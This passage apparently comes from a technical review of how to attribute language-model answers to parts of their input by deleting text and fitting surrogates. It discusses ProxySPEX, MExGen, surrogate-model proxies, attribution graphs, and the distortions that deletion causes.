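In the example where both sentences are needed, the product s₁s₂ comes with terms for s₁ and s₂ alone. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found this hierarchy in language models too. They listed the largest coefficients that SPEX found for 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For a typical product on the list, more than 80% of the terms formed by removing one of its features were also listed. This is unsurprising if models often need several features together, because requiring k features produces equally large coefficients for all their subsets.

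ProxySPEX uses the hierarchy to make fewer model calls. It draws random masks, fits gradient-boosted decision trees to the model's outputs, and extracts the interaction coefficients from the trees. The trees are good at building larger interactions from smaller ones because they split on one feature at a time. Keeping about 200 coefficients preserved most of the trees' accuracy.

The experiments used between 2n·log₂n and 8n·log₂n masks for n features, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX for equally accurate surrogates, and predicts the model's outputs about 15% to 25% better than the lasso. ProxySPEX kept improving as the sample grew, after the lasso had stopped. With these smaller samples, SPEX was competitive with the lasso only at the upper end of the range.

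The trees did poorly on artificial functions made only of five-feature products, where there are no smaller products to indicate the larger ones. The paper's main text and appendix also name different Llama models for the HotpotQA and DROP tests, which makes those results harder to reproduce.

### When the model returns only text

ContextCite needs the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which some commercial models do not provide. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduces MExGen, a framework that has the model write a new answer for each perturbed input and then scores how similar that answer is to the original. MExGen offers several scores, including one that compares numerical representations of the two answers and another that uses a separate model to estimate whether the original answer implies the new one.

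The similarity score determines which changes in the answer the regression can detect. "The museum closed for four years" and "The museum closed for five years" may get a high similarity score, although only one is correct. If the model always writes its most probable answer, deleting a sentence from the input can lower that answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.6 without changing its wording. The score then stays the same and the deleted sentence gets no credit, as in the earlier regression on predicted labels.

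MExGen's version of LIME, confusingly also named C-LIME, removes only a few parts of the input at a time, so its coefficients are closer to occlusion than ContextCite's are. It makes a set number of model calls per part, such as ten. To reduce the number of calls, MExGen can score whole sentences first, then split only the important ones into phrases or words.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that MExGen ranked the most relevant parts of the input first more often than SHAP's text method and Captum's LIME did, even though they allowed those two methods at least as many model calls as MExGen. Some scores computed only from the output text gave explanations very similar to those from log-probabilities, but this depended on the model and the task.

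*RoPE-LIME* (2026) keeps the closed model's answer but runs the perturbed inputs through a small open model, whose probabilities it can read. This is cheaper, but the coefficients describe the small model. They explain the closed model only if both respond to deletions in the same way.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) measured how well that assumption holds by deleting sentences from yes-or-no questions in the BoolQ dataset. The agreement between two models' attributions had a median of 0.451 and was lower than the agreement between their predictions for every pair of models. The median fell to 0.168 for single words. Two models that usually give the same answer can therefore depend on different parts of the text, so an open model's explanation is weak evidence about a closed one.

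Running the target model itself avoids this problem but takes more computation. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) fits a weighted lasso to prompts of about 15 to 24 sentences, using 1,000 perturbations. Its formula has no intercept, which can distort the coefficients, as described earlier. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) aims to reduce the computation by studying how many model calls are enough to approximate the effect of deleting each passage on its own, under a stability assumption.

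### Answers that build on earlier text

Deletion can miss a sentence whose influence passes through text the model has already written. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer that first states a person's birth year, 1990, and then their age, 34. When ContextCite explains the age, it keeps the first part of the answer. Deleting the source of the birth year from the context therefore changes little, because the model can calculate the age from the year it has already stated.

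Step-by-step reasoning has many such links, so a single list of coefficients for the final answer can leave out sentences the reasoning depends on. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) arranges attributions in a graph instead. In the age example, a graph could connect the age to the birth year and the birth year to its source. Each connection is still an attribution score, and an error in an early score can affect everything traced through that connection.

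### What deletion does to meaning

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the sentences that remain. In another example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John, so the shortened context contains a false claim. The coefficient of Charlie's sentence then reflects both the loss of true information and the effect of the false claim.

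The rebuilding step can also create interactions between sentences. In HotpotQA, ContextCite removes a document's title only when all of the document's sentences are deleted. If the document has more than one sentence, a surrogate may then show an interaction between them that comes from removing the title.

Deleting single words does more damage to grammar and can turn "never fails" into "fails". Kang and colleagues instead replace each removed word with a token that stands for an unknown word. This keeps the other words in position, but the model's training data may have contained few texts full of such tokens. Another method, ReAGent, fills the gaps with words predicted by a second language model, so its scores, like those of LIME-LLM, depend on the replacements.

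### What the coefficients leave out about the model's workings

Two models with the same outputs on every mask get the same explanation, even if they compute those outputs differently. A model may also use a sentence that has a zero coefficient, because deleting the sentence changes the output little if it repeats something the model learned in training.

*Surrogate Fidelity* gives more direct evidence of this gap. Its measurements include the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads and updates. When the researchers deleted the same text from two models' inputs, the sizes of the changes in the residual stream agreed well (r² = 0.86), but the parts of those changes that move the log-odds agreed much less (r² = 0.20). A deletion can therefore have a large effect inside a model and still get a small coefficient, because the regression captures only the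 part of the effect that reaches the chosen output.

Studying a model's internal parts with the same regression requires switching those parts off. Butler and colleagues did this with attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between tokens. They switched off 5,000 random subsets of the 96 heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B, one subset at a time, and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 history questions for each. They then used surrogates fitted with ProxySPEX and the lasso to choose which heads to keep. ProxySPEX's choices gave higher accuracy on the remaining questions. The coefficients show which heads and combinations of heads affect accuracy on these questions, but not what information the heads move.
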